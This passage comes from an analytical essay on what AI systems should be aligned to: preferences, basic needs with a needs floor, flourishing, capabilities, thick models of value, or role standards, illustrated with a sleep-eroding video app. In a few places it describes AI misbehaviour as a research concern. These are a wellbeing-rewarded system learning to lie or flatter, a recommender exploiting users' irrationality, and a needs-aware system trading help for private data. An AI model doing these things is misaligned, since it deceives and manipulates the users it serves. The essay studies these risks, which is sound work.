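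At the participation level, the woman must be rested enough to work and see her friends, and able to decide how she uses the app. At the critical level, she must also be able to question how such apps work and join others in getting them changed. It is hard to see the critical level as necessary for avoiding serious harm. The development scholar Des Gasper objected that Doyal and Gough over-reach by deriving needs from avoiding harm and then using them to support something closer to flourishing. He also found the theory too sparse because it leaves out parts of life, such as sex and religion, that not everybody requires. In *Lists and thresholds*, Gough calls the criticism "well taken" but still defends the distinction between the two levels. The participation level is easier to defend as a minimum that an AI system must protect for everyone.

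### Needs and satisfiers

Bedouin herders and young New Yorkers would say they need very different things. Doyal and Gough deal with such differences by distinguishing needs from the "satisfiers" that meet them, a distinction they borrow from the Chilean economist Manfred Max-Neef. In the mid-1980s, he and his colleagues developed a theory of needs for community development in Latin America. They held that human needs are few and the same everywhere, and listed nine: subsistence, protection, affection, understanding, participation, idleness, creation, identity and freedom. Satisfiers vary from one culture to another. Protection, for example, can come from a house, a family or an insurance scheme.

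Max-Neef also classified satisfiers by their effects on other needs. Four of his types are easy to find in a video app:

| Satisfier | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Synergic | Meets several needs at once | A weekly film night with friends |
| Singular | Meets one need and leaves the others alone | A comedy after dinner |
| Inhibiting | Meets one need to excess, so that others go unmet | Six episodes in a row, until 2 a.m. |
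| Pseudo-satisfier | Seems to meet a need for a while but makes it harder to meet later | Videos that take the place of company and leave less time for friends |

Max-Neef's model is still quite widely used, according to *Understanding Max-Neef's model of human needs as a practical toolkit* (2023). Because it distinguishes needs from the satisfiers that meet them, preferences still matter a great deal even in a system that serves needs. One person relaxes by listening to music and another by walking in the mountains, and neither a physiologist nor an algorithm can tell what works for whom without consulting them. Doyal and Gough likewise want decisions about how best to meet a need to draw on both experts' knowledge and the experience of the people concerned.

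The theorists disagree, however, on whether relaxing is a need. Max-Neef lists idleness and Braybrooke lists recreation, but Doyal and Gough's eleven items include nothing similar. A designer who cuts the woman's viewing to protect her health is therefore trading one need against another on Max-Neef's list, but on Doyal and Gough's is only taking away something she wants but does not need.

### Independence from wants

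A person's preference for Bowie over the Beatles depends on their own attitudes, while their need for clean water depends on human physiology. Gough uses this contrast to argue that preferences are a poor standard for judging the institutions that shape them. If a market leads people to want what it sells, their satisfaction with their purchases is weak evidence that the market serves them well.

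The argument applies even more directly to recommender systems. If the app gradually trains the woman to like short clips and then shows them to her, it satisfies her preferences and looks like a success. But showing her more clips cannot reduce the amount of sleep she needs. A system that aims to meet needs therefore has less to gain from manipulating what people want. Russell admits he has not solved the problem of such manipulation.

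Needs also provide guidance where there are no preferences to observe. People who will be born in 2100 have made no choices yet, and nobody knows what music they will like. They will certainly need food, shelter and health care, as Gough points out, although nobody can predict which satisfiers they will use. A system that plans a water supply could take account of these future people's needs.

According to Reader's *A Philosophy of Need*, Wiggins argues that sensible people deliberate by asking what to prefer, which depends partly on what they vitally need, rather than how to satisfy as many of their preferences as possible. If the woman asks an assistant whether she should watch another episode, it can at least give her a reason to stop by telling her that she has slept five hours a night all week. Telling her that she will probably want to watch it doesn't help her much, because she is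 still making up her mind.

The independence is incomplete, though. If Miller is right that needs depend on society, a company can create them. If employers in a city began to hire only through one app, people there would need the app to earn a living. A system scored on meeting needs could therefore raise its score by making itself indispensable. Designers can limit this by measuring whether people have work and health, rather than whether they have access to a particular means of getting them.

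### Moral priority

Most people think a starving child's wish for water matters more than a gourmet's wish for extra seasoning, and not just because the child's wish is stronger. Needs theorists put the child's claim first. The philosopher Henry Shue, whom Gough quotes, complained that standard economics treats both wishes as preferences of the same kind.

Reader traces Wiggins's interest in needs to plans for new ring roads in London, where the total time saved by drivers outweighed the destruction of people's homes. Suppose a road saves a million drivers two minutes each per day, or about 33,000 hours in total. It also destroys 200 homes, and the planners count each lost home as equal to 100 hours of driving time a day. The homes then count for 20,000 hours, so the planners build the road. They could give each home more weight, but a large enough number of drivers would outweigh any fixed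 weight.

Giving needs strict priority avoids this result but creates another problem. Somebody will eventually die on almost every road. If a small risk to one person's life outranked any amount of convenience, nobody could build roads or drive to a concert. Once needs include protection from danger, as Colton argues they should, their priority must apply only to risks above some level.

Priority also depends on how serious the harm is. The philosopher James Griffin imagined a group of scholars who would rather have a library extension than exercise equipment. Exercise promotes health, which is a need, but it would be odd to insist on the equipment. A needs theorist can reply that the scholars could go for a walk, so they would not be seriously harmed without the equipment. That is reasonable, but it means that calling something a need does not by itself give it priority.

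Fletcher, in *Needing and Necessity*, concludes more generally that if to need something is to require it to avoid harm, then the harm is what matters morally, and needs are not a fundamental part of morality. This is a good objection to philosophers who want to rebuild ethics around needs. It weakens the case for needs in AI much less, because a designer who wants to protect people from serious harm can treat a list of needs as a list of things whose lack usually causes such harm.

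Another question is who is responsible for meeting a need. Doyal and Gough argue that a society cannot consistently impose duties on people without ensuring that they can carry them out. This argument supports a welfare state more clearly than it supports duties for a video company. A simpler reason to hold the company responsible is that its own product is helping to keep the woman awake.

### Having enough

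Needs, unlike preferences, can be met in full, so they give an AI system a point at which to stop. Gough argues that beyond a certain threshold, more food or housing does not improve health further, and large amounts of some things, such as vitamins A and D, are harmful.

Some needs are harder to satisfy in full. Gough concedes that enormous spending on health care can still buy small improvements, and that education and economic security are similar, to a lesser extent. A system that had to meet every medical need completely might never do anything else.

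Because needs have thresholds, they also leave many choices undecided. Once the woman has slept enough, her need for sleep gives the app no reason to recommend a documentary rather than a comedy. Other needs may help a little, but nobody needs one comedy rather than another. Most of a recommender's choices are of this kind, and needs alone give it no basis for making them, so it would also have to use preferences or some richer idea of wellbeing.

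Needs also cannot stand in for one another. More education does not help a person who is starving. A system that adds everything into one total, as in Harsanyi's theorem, could offset hunger with schooling, provided the weights allowed it. Doyal and Gough's theory calls for a separate threshold for each need:

$$N_i(d)\ge n_i\quad\text{for every need } i,$$

where $N_i(d)$ is how far design $d$ meets need $i$ and $n_i$ is the level that counts as enough.

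### Comparing people

Adding up people's preferences, as Harsanyi proposed, requires a common scale for comparing them between people, which preferences alone do not provide. Needs can be compared using external measures, such as hours of sleep. If Ann sleeps four hours a night and Ben sleeps seven, Ann is probably worse off in that respect, whatever either of them says.

Gough argues that such comparisons work even between cultures. People in different societies have different names and explanations for tuberculosis, but it disables them in similar ways. He makes the same case for severe depression, which involves hopelessness, indecision and lack of energy in every culture, however people interpret it.

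Comparing different needs is much harder. There is no agreed way to judge whether a man who has lost two hours of sleep is worse off than a woman who has lost touch with her closest friend. If needs cannot substitute for one another, there may be no exact answer. Needs therefore have the largest advantage over preferences when a system deals with one need at a time. A system that allocates scarce help among people with different needs still requires a rule for ranking those needs.

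### A needs floor

The thresholds and moral priority of needs together suggest a design that serves both needs and preferences. The system would have a needs floor, a minimum level of need satisfaction that it must protect before it pursues anything else. Gough notes that Rawls made a similar suggestion in his work on justice, where he thought that a principle requiring society to meet citizens' basic needs might come before even the principle that protects their basic liberties.

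Suppose the video company compares three designs for the woman and averages the results over a week, including the weekend, when she has no alarm. The numbers are invented.

| Design | Preference score | Hours of sleep |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited autoplay | 10 | 5 |
| Stop at midnight | 8 | 6.5 |
| Close at 11 p.m. | 4 | 8 |

A company that maximizes preference satisfaction chooses unlimited autoplay. If it maximizes sleep, it closes the app at 11 p.m. With a floor of six hours, it first rules out autoplay and then chooses the remaining design that she likes best, which is the stop at midnight. In symbols, it solves

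$$\max_d P(d)\quad\text{subject to}\quad S(d)\ge 6,$$

where $P$ is the preference score and $S$ is hours of sleep.

Maximizing sleep is a poor way to serve a need. Compared with the midnight design, it halves the preference score to add an hour and a half of sleep, even if the person already had enough to avoid serious harm. Critics who think an AI serving needs would send everybody to bed early mistakenly treat a need as something to maximize.

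The company could also combine the two columns in a weighted sum. If each hour of sleep is worth two points, autoplay gets 20, the midnight stop 21 and the 11 p.m. closing 20, so the midnight stop wins again. But the two methods give different results if a new series raises autoplay's preference score to 15 and its total to 25. The floor still rules autoplay out, while the weighted sum now favours it, because a high enough preference score can outweigh the woman's lost sleep.

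Because the floor is firm, it would also reject a design that left her with 5.9 hours of sleep, even if she valued it enormously, perhaps because it let her watch her sister's wedding live from another continent. Averaging over a week helps, since she can stay up for the wedding and catch up on sleep later. But any floor treats a small difference at the threshold as decisive.

The result also depends heavily on where the floor is set. Any floor up to 5 hours permits autoplay. A floor above 5 and up to 6.5 hours leads to the midnight stop, and one above 6.5 and up to 8 closes the app at 11. The recommended seven hours would therefore close the app at 11, but the strict definition of need may require less, so most of the argument between designers might be about the half hour between 6.5 and 7.

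A defender of informed preferences could object that the example uses the wrong scores. If the 10 for autoplay only reflects what the woman does at 1 a.m., her informed preferences might give autoplay a 6, and the midnight stop would score higher without any floor. The floor changes the result only when she would knowingly and repeatedly choose too little sleep, or when the company cannot tell what she would choose on reflection. The second situation is surely much more common, so even a preferentist has a practical reason to consider a floor.

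### Needs-aware AI

Authors such as Kai-Fu Lee have predicted that AI will learn to serve human needs. In *Needs and artificial intelligence*, Human and Watkins (2022) call for "needs-aware" AI. They want developers to identify the needs a system should serve, use them in its design and decisions, and evaluate it by whether it meets them. They also suggest using AI to discover needs and match them with ways of satisfying them.

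Human and Watkins admit that nobody has a generally accepted definition of need. A one-line definition "does not seem to be feasible", and they doubt that it would be desirable. Their working description of a need is a necessity for the wellbeing or functioning of a system, which can be a person, an organization or a whole society. This is much broader than Wiggins's idea. A company may need profits to function, so under this description a needs-aware app could count the company's need for advertising revenue alongside the woman's need for sleep. They want AI systems to balance needs at all these levels but don't provide a way to do it.

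In a preprint of the article, Human and Watkins (2022) describe a continuum from needs-blind systems, which ignore needs altogether, to needs-based systems, which give them the central place. They think needs-blind AI is dominant and meets people's needs mostly as a side effect. One of their more concrete suggestions is to supplement ordinary statistical prediction with the probability of necessity, a measure from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It is the probability that an outcome would not have happened without a certain cause, given that both occurred. If the woman slept seven hours and had a good day at work, the measure is the chance that she would not have had a good day without those seven hours. This is close to what Wiggins's definition requires, whereas a correlation between sleep and good days might only show that she sleeps well when work is quiet.

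They also warn that a system that knows what people need could exploit them, for example by meeting a person's need only if that person does something in return. A lonely user would find it hard to refuse an app that offers company in exchange for private information.

So far this is mainly a research programme. Human and Watkins say of their questions, "We do not propose answers", and their article contains no working system. A shorter editorial, *Needs-aware Artificial Intelligence* (Watkins and Human, 2022), lists how to measure needs, and how to tell whether something has met them, among the open questions. There is some groundwork, including a 2017 ontology of human needs cited in the editorial, a formal vocabulary that software can use to describe them. Researchers have also tried needs-mining, which analyses social media posts and other data. But needs-mining looks for needs, desires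 and preferences together, and a person who posts that they "need" coffee has mostly revealed a preference.

The filters in the travel recommenders tested in 2026 work much like a needs floor, but they protect the satisfaction of preferences. A developer who wanted a needs floor would have to make them measure, say, physical safety or access to health care instead. The night-time breaks that the European Commission wants from TikTok are simpler still. A break at midnight can protect sleep without any model of the user or any general definition of need, although it will also interrupt a night-shift worker who has just woken up.

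## The case for wellbeing, reasoned values or role standards

A system that puts basic needs first still has to decide what to do once they are met, and a designer could leave that to people's preferences. Some critics of preferentism think this returns to preferences too soon. They agree with needs theorists that people's wants are a poor target, but they want AI to do more than help people avoid serious harm. Some propose a flourishing life as the target, and others propose the reasons behind people's choices. A third group would judge an AI system by how well it performs its role, much as people judge a teacher.

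### Flourishing

In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) make the most ambitious recent case for wellbeing. Several work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic and others at universities, but they write in a personal capacity. They compare alignment research to twentieth-century psychology, which concentrated on mental illness and found that its diagnostic measures could not determine what a good life is. They argue that most alignment research similarly teaches systems what to avoid. For example, a chatbot that refuses every request for help with a bomb can still flatter its users.

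They call this problem "floor without ceiling". Their floor is a list of things an AI system must not do, whereas a needs floor limits how badly off a person can become. The complaint still applies to a needs floor, because needs can be met in full.

Laukkonen and colleagues define positive alignment as building AI that stays safe and also supports human and ecological flourishing, in ways that users define for themselves. Flourishing covers physical and mental health, life satisfaction, meaning and purpose, character, and close relationships. Doyal and Gough's list of needs covers some of the same things, but it includes relationships only as far as health and autonomy require them. A friendship can keep deepening well after it has met that standard. Flourishing can also involve hardship, so an app that only maximized happiness would miss part of it.

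Laukkonen and colleagues draw on several theories of wellbeing without choosing between them. To the three families of theory described earlier they add perfectionism, which holds that living well means exercising human capacities excellently. They expect the elements to support one another, because virtues help people achieve meaningful goals, and achieving those goals makes them satisfied and happy. That is plausible over a lifetime, but less so on a single evening, when the app has to recommend either a comedy the woman will enjoy or a demanding documentary she may be glad to have seen. A hedonist would probably pick the comedy and a perfectionist the documentary, so an app that draws on both theories still needs a way to weigh them.

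They answer that the woman should decide. They distinguish "consented guidance", where a user authorizes a system to help her act on her own higher-order goals, from "technocratic imposition", where somebody else defines or enforces those goals. She could tell the app in the afternoon that she wants to be in bed by 11:30 and to learn some history. They also think people should be free to choose a system that just follows instructions.

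This does not settle what the system should do when its own assessment of her flourishing contradicts what she wants. Laukkonen and colleagues raise this problem and also ask who has the standing to define flourishing. They think any central attempt to define it would end in paternalism or authoritarianism, and they propose "polycentric" governance, in which many overlapping bodies have a say. Communities and competing firms would adapt a general model to their own ideas of a good life. In one example, a parent buys a homeschooling package from an educational charity.

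Such a market would limit the power of any one AI company, but it would mostly serve the preferences of whoever chooses the package, which in this example is the parent and not the child. And if flourishing is whatever an adult authorizes, the target becomes very similar to her informed preferences. The woman who would knowingly ruin her health could authorize an app that helps her do it. To prevent this, designers would have to decide which parts of her flourishing she cannot waive, and her basic needs are the obvious candidates. User authorship therefore only postpones the choice between preferences and needs until the two conflict.

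Wellbeing is also hard to measure. *Positive AI* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2024), an earlier case for wellbeing as an objective for AI, explains that a company would have to work out which dimensions of wellbeing matter for its product, trace changes in them to particular features and turn people's experiences into numbers. Wellbeing changes slowly, while AI systems optimize in fast cycles. If the woman is happier in June than she was in March, the app may have helped, or she may have found a better job, and the company has probably changed its recommender many times in between.

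Laukkonen and colleagues suggest looking for short-term signs that predict long-term flourishing. One is a change in how autonomous, competent and connected to others a user feels. Another is whether an assistant helps a user finish a task while teaching them to do it alone. These are better proxies than clicks, but a system that optimized for a feeling of competence could produce it by praising people.

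### Capabilities

A capability is a real opportunity to do or be something valuable, whether or not the person takes it. The economist Amartya Sen, who developed the idea, compared a starving person with one who is fasting. Both go without food, but only the fasting person could eat.

The idea had a large effect on development policy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, needs played an important role in global efforts against poverty in the 1970s and early 1980s, until capabilities replaced them in the late 1980s. Policymakers seem to have lost confidence in needs, and many of the most influential thought capabilities were a more sophisticated framework. Sen had criticized needs programmes for concentrating on goods, even though people need different amounts of the same good to be equally healthy. A pregnant woman, for example, needs more food than she did before. Critics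 also complained that distributing goods by need treats people as passive recipients and lets outsiders decide what they require. The capabilities approach focuses on what people can do with what they have, and leaves them to decide whether to do it.

It is not clear that the policymakers were right to reject needs. Doyal and Gough published their theory of human need in 1991, after the change. The theory separates needs from the goods that satisfy them and makes autonomy a basic need, which answers much of this criticism. The policymakers may have rejected a cruder idea of needs than the one its defenders now hold.

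The two approaches still give different results for the video app. Suppose the needs floor is six hours of sleep.

| What happens | Needs floor | Capability to get enough sleep |
|---|---|---|
| She could easily stop, chooses to go on watching and sleeps five hours | Not met | She has it |
| She wants to stop, autoplay keeps defeating her and she sleeps five hours | Not met | She lacks it, or nearly does |
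| The app locks at 11 p.m. and she sleeps eight hours | Met | She has it, but has lost the chance to watch late |

Capabilities come between needs and flourishing. They go beyond what people need to avoid serious harm and can include, for example, the chance to learn history. A person has that capability even if they never use it, but a life with no learning, friendship or purpose would not be flourishing, however many opportunities it contained.

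An app that protected capabilities could leave the woman's evening to her own preferences and still make sure that she can stop. This is attractive, but the app would have to distinguish real opportunities from nominal ones. Viewing history alone doesn't show the difference, because it is the same in the first two rows of the table. Nor is it enough that the app can be closed, since that is true of every video app and counting it as a real opportunity to sleep would protect nothing. Somebody also has to decide which opportunities matter. Nussbaum, the philosopher who did most to extend Sen's approach, proposed a list of central capabilities, while Sen declined to fix one. The choice affects what the app is aligned to, because a list limited to health and basic autonomy would be very close to a list of needs, while a list of whatever people want would make preferences the target again.

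### Values with reasons attached

London and Heidari's formal account of AI assistance defines wellbeing by capabilities rather than preferences, which lets them distinguish a trivial favour from real help with a person's plans in life. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) cites this account as an example of a broader approach it calls "thick models of value".

Edelman and colleagues object that a preference ranking records what somebody chose but not why. A person who puts career before relationships gets the same ranking whether the reason is ambition or pressure from others. Defenders of informed preferences would correct for such pressure. Edelman and colleagues reply that every correction depends on a judgment that preferences cannot supply, such as what counts as full information or which conditions make a choice unreliable. This seriously challenges the idea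 that informed preferences let designers avoid taking a view on what is good for people.

They also think it is not enough to write values down in ordinary language, as AI companies do when they tell a model to be helpful. Suppose a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam. Handing them over helps the student pass, while refusing helps the student learn. Explaining the material without giving the answers might do some of both. The word "helpful" doesn't determine which of these the model should do.

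A thick model would record what a person values, why they value it, and how it connects to their other values. The "full stack" in the title covers both AI systems and the institutions around them. At present, a user's wish for meaningful connection becomes an engagement figure for the recommender, then daily active users for the company, then quarterly revenue for the market. Edelman and colleagues want each step to preserve the original value.

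For this to work, a system has to separate values from everything else people say and do. One version of the approach uses the definition from *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, which accepts criteria that are part of living well and excludes merely instrumental ones such as "acquiring wealth", because people want wealth for the sake of something else. When a user says she wants to be healthy, the assistant might ask what she cares about and find that it is vitality and joy in physical activity. It would then plan around those rather than just try to improve her blood tests. Slogans such as "Abolish the Police" don't qualify on their own, since they may express loyalty to a group or a more complicated concern.

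Researchers have tried out this definition in interviews run by a language model. One question was how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The interviewer asked participants what they would pay attention to in choosing a response, rather than asking for their preferences, which would have divided them into those for and against. Some participants first gave answers like "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible", but on reflection they paid attention to things like whether the girl could consult trusted mentors with more life experience.

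Participants then judged whether somebody becomes wiser by following one value rather than another in that situation. The researchers combined these judgments into a "moral graph", from which an algorithm can pick out the values that the group considers wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its output were fair, even if their own value didn't win. This is strong agreement on a divisive subject, but it shows only that people accepted the procedure. Whether the resulting advice would be good for the girl may depend largely on which mentors she consults. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations.

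A preferentist could fairly object that this approach still relies on a theory of the good life, since deciding what counts as a value is itself a value judgment. Edelman and colleagues reply that they restrict only the form of values, as a grammar determines what counts as a sentence but not what people may say. The comparison helps to defend the rule against slogans, but it works less well for the rule against instrumental criteria. A man who grew up poor might regard having money as part of a dignified life rather than a means to one, and excluding it would mean rejecting his view of what is valuable.

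The rule also creates a problem for needs such as sleep, which people mostly want for what it lets them do. That makes sleep about as instrumental as wealth. A thick model could still record that the woman needs sleep to be patient with her children, and protect her sleep for that reason. But her sleep would then matter only as much as the value it supports, and would lose the priority that needs theorists give it. Designers could avoid this by treating health as a value for everyone, whether or not a person mentions it, but that would decide the question in favour of needs.

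### The ideal of a good assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI systems should be aligned with the standards appropriate to their roles instead of with preferences. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general-purpose assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant. Laukkonen and colleagues take up the idea and add that a tutor should observe the professional ethics of teaching.

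Part of the argument is that developers already align models to standards rather than preferences, but misdescribe what they are doing. When annotators compare two answers for RLHF, they usually judge whether an answer is truthful, harmless or follows the instructions, not which one they would want in their own lives. A driving examiner can likewise assess a left turn without wanting to go left. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call these "goodness-of-a-kind" judgments. On this reading, the comparisons are evidence about the standard that alignment is targeting.

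The distinction affects what developers should do with the data. Suppose they ask users whether they would personally enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted stories, and most say yes. The developers can add up the answers to learn what people would enjoy, but they would need to ask a different question to learn how a model ought to behave. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might deserve a veto. The argument applies well to paid annotators with written criteria, but less well to users who press the thumbs-up button because an answer pleased them.

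Roles also offer guidance where preferences give out. A person's informed preferences can change because they take up a new way of life, or just drift, and neither the old preferences nor the new ones need be more rational. A system whose job is to satisfy preferences then has no way to tell which set to serve. The ideal of a good assistant is at least about how to behave in such a situation. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues sketch it, a good assistant:

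- doesn't assume that it knows what the person wants, or that a preference from one context carries over to another;
- helps the person make an informed choice when the options are hard to compare, without pretending to know which is best;
- respects the person's values, which can take priority over an immediate request, and lets them change without manipulating them;
- respects other people, so it might try to dissuade a user who wishes harm out of anger, and might refuse to harm anyone directly.

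Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that everyone with a stake in a system should negotiate its standards, rather than researchers settling the ideal by themselves. To the objection that people won't agree, they answer that a system could follow norms that people would hypothetically agree to, and that where a system hardly affects anyone but its user, people can each run their own version. They also point out that agreeing on norms is probably much easier than agreeing on a scale for comparing everybody's preferences, which Harsanyi's approach requires. This last reply seems the strongest. Hypothetical agreement is less reassuring, because somebody has to decide what people would agree to.

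Even with full agreement, the standard has to specify what a good assistant does when a person's wants and needs conflict. A good butler brings another drink when asked, but a good nurse might not. Both are excellent at helping people, so requiring an assistant to be helpful doesn't settle which one it should resemble. Some roles have a familiar answer, such as teaching, where most people think whether pupils learn matters more than whether they would like an easier lesson. A video app has no comparable tradition. If its role is like a cinema's, it should show the woman what she came to see, but if its role is more like a friend's, it might mention the time. People writing the standard would still have to choose between preferences and needs, though they could choose differently for each role and would have to defend their choices in public.

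### Accuracy, honesty and lawfulness

Another risk of negotiation is that people might agree on something bad. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, also reject preferentism but argue that even coherent and widely held preferences can make societies dysfunctional. In one survey they cite, fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that accepting a bribe on the job is never justifiable. In another, 68% of Europeans agreed that bribery or connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services. The European figure is weaker evidence for their case, since people can know that connections work and still resent it. But if most of the people negotiating considered bribery acceptable, they could write it into the standard for a good assistant.

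Kazeev and Phan therefore want some standards that nobody can negotiate away. A system should aim at competence, within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. One can write this as

$$\max_a K(a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad a\in A\cap H\cap L,$$

where $K(a)$ is how well a response $a$ solves the user's problem, and $A$, $H$ and $L$ are the sets of accurate, honest and lawful responses. No gain in $K$ can justify a response outside these sets. A system can always satisfy the limits by refusing, so it refuses when no other response qualifies. Under this rule, a model may draft a persuasive sales pitch but may not invent a customer testimonial.

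They call the whole arrangement a floor. It has the same structure as a needs floor but protects different things. It limits what the AI may say and do, so a system could follow it perfectly while the woman slept four hours a night.

The honesty limit matters most for anyone who wants AI to serve wellbeing. A system that developers reward for good outcomes may learn to lie when lying produces them. For example, overstating how well a treatment works can make patients more likely to take it. Kazeev and Phan regard such lies and flattery as the same fault because both deceive people, whether to improve their lives or to win their approval, and their rule excludes both. The rule still lets a system choose what to emphasize and when to say it, as an honest doctor does, so the system could steer people by selective emphasis.

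Above the floor, Kazeev and Phan want AI to adapt to local culture, including on real trade-offs such as individual ambition against duty to family. Critics can object that the floor is itself a product of one culture, the post-Enlightenment West. Kazeev and Phan concede that they defend it from within a tradition, but reply that each part can be judged by something other than people's approval. They judge accuracy against the facts, competence by results, honesty by whether what a model says matches its internal probabilities, and the rule of law by how predictably and impersonally officials apply the rules. They also argue that accurate information and predictable rules make almost any goal easier to reach, and describe this as "an objectivity of means, not of ends".

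That is a good defence of accuracy, but it works less well for lawfulness, because a government can apply a cruel law predictably. It also leaves the floor weaker than Kazeev and Phan suggest. One of their own examples is the physical punishment of children, which roughly 30% of adults worldwide believe is necessary to raise a child properly and which is legal at home in more than 130 jurisdictions. If a parent in one of them asked how to do it, an accurate assistant would have to be truthful about the harm to the child's development and mental health, but the three limits would not stop it from helping. To rule that out, a designer has to judge that the child's needs come before the parent's wishes.

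Kazeev and Phan let the user's goal determine what counts as a good result, so competence doesn't fill the gap. In practice this is close to satisfying stated preferences within limits. If the woman asks how to stay awake until 2 a.m., a competent assistant will tell her, and it will answer truthfully if she asks about driving to work afterwards. It will help her equally well if she asks how to get to bed by 11:30, and the floor gives it no reason to favour either request.

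## Whether people's preferences show what is good for them

The case against preferentism rests largely on the claim that people often want what is bad for them. Relying on better-informed preferences can correct this when people are misinformed, but it may not help someone who can't stop watching videos, because they may already have all the facts.

### Mistakes and temptation

Suppose the woman with the video app stays up because she believes coffee will make her safe to drive in the morning. Her preference for a third hour of videos then rests on a mistake. The preferentist can reasonably reply that she wanted both a late night and a safe drive, and that correcting her belief helps her see that she can't have both.

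Such corrections do change what people want. *Constructive Alignment* mentions earlier research in which students' educational preferences rested partly on inaccurate folk theories and shifted once researchers corrected those theories. The paper proposes that an AI system should at least not increase the factual errors that a person's preferences depend on. This rule covers only errors of fact, so it doesn't permit the system to correct anyone's morals. The rule is sensible, but an app that has only her viewing history can't determine what she believes about coffee.

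Weak self-control is harder to deal with, because the person may know exactly how the late night will affect them. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) tried to measure how much of people's phone use weak self-control explains. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram advertisements and had them install an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

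The researchers offered a random group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Separately, they gave a random group a tool for setting daily limits on each app. A new limit took effect the next day, and in most cases the user could not immediately override it.

The payments cut use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%, which mainly shows that people respond to money. But the same group used the apps 19 minutes a day less in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. This suggests that using the apps now makes people use them more later. The limit tool cut use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks, though nobody paid participants to use it. Of those who had it, 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept those limits into the final weeks. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 for three weeks' access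 to the tool, which they would have no reason to do if they were happy with how long they used the apps.

From these results, Allcott and colleagues estimated that people would use the apps 48 minutes a day less (31%) if they had no self-control problems. This is more than the reduction from the limits because, in their model, overuse today also strengthens the habit tomorrow. The estimate depends on the model's assumptions, and the participants had chosen to take part. They also had step-by-step help in the surveys to set limits that matched their own ideal, so a similar tool that people had to find in a settings menu would probably reduce use less.

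People differ widely around this average. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, reports that about 42% of participants did not want to change how long they used their phones. Self-control problems accounted for less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. An hour of viewing is therefore fairly good evidence of what some people want but poor evidence of what others want.

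It is less clear that the overuse did much harm. The payments raised an index of wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly because people could concentrate better. The limits raised it by 0.04, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither had a significant effect on happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression. The reductions lasted only weeks, and larger effects might take longer to appear, but the results don't suggest that overuse was seriously harming the average participant.

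A preferentist can accept this experiment's results. They show people's plans conflicting with their behaviour, and the researchers found this without a theory of human needs. The limits participants set look more like a settled preference than a passing resolution. Participants may have sided with their earlier selves because they set the limits in advance, when they felt no temptation, but they kept them for weeks after experiencing being cut off. They also reported that they less often used their phones for longer than they intended.

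### Two readings of the same record

Allcott and his co-authors could detect weak self-control because they changed people's options and observed what happened. A company that only records choices has weaker evidence. If a viewer picks a short clip over a film 80% of the time, she may prefer clips, or she may prefer films and choose badly, and the record fits both explanations equally well. The standard model concludes that she prefers clips because it assumes that people usually choose what they prefer.

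The Boltzmann model gives $\Delta$, the clip's utility minus the film's, as $\ln 4/\beta$, which is 1.39 when $\beta=1$. If $\beta=-1$, she tends to pick the worse option, and $\Delta$ is $-1.39$, so the film has the higher utility. Under both hypotheses, she has an 80% chance of picking the clip every evening, so watching her for another year will not show which is true.

Hardly anybody consistently chooses what they like least, but a more believable story gives the same result. Suppose clips have a pull, $t$, that makes her more likely to choose them without making them any better for her. With $\beta=1$, the record now shows only that

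$$\Delta+t=\ln 4\approx 1.39.$$

With no pull, she prefers the clip by 1.39. With a pull of 2.77, she prefers the film by the same amount.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that the problem is general. It describes a person by a reward function $R$, which represents what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, $\pi=p(R)$. For any reward function, some planner would produce the same behaviour. The observer therefore cannot use behaviour to rule out any account of what the person wants without assuming something about the planner.

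Scientists often settle this kind of ambiguity by choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the person. Take a program for someone who wants $R$ and plans with $p$. Adding little more than two minus signs turns it into a program for someone who wants the exact opposite and plans in the opposite way:

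$$(-p)(-R)=p(R)=\pi.$$

The two programs predict the same behaviour and are almost the same length, so simplicity can't separate them either.

Choosing the simplest explanation may even lead to an absurd one. One of the simplest is that the viewer wants nothing and just happens to behave as she does. Another is that everything she does is exactly what she wants, which is roughly what a company assumes when it treats every click as a preference. A realistic account would have to include how strongly each bias affects her, so it would probably need a longer program, though Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this without proving it.

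They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions", assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong that observation cannot supply. Humans make them constantly. If a man is red in the face and shouting insults, other people assume that he is angry and not enjoying himself. Asking the viewer what she prefers does not avoid the problem, because her answer is also behaviour that has to be interpreted. A designer still has to assume that what she says at noon is more reliable than what she does at 1 a.m.

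This is less damaging to preferentism than it may look. Russell already wants machines to have a model of human error, and few people would object to assuming that the viewer isn't trying to defeat herself. But in ordinary cases, reasonable people disagree about whether she likes clips or can't resist them. Even with more data, a designer must still decide which choices are mistakes. The decision has consequences. In *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, Gorman and Armstrong (2022) simulated a recommender that exploited users' irrationality. Users finished 77% of its videos, against 46% for a recommender that served only their preferences, but the exploitative recommender left them worse off than if they had done something else.

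### Wanting less

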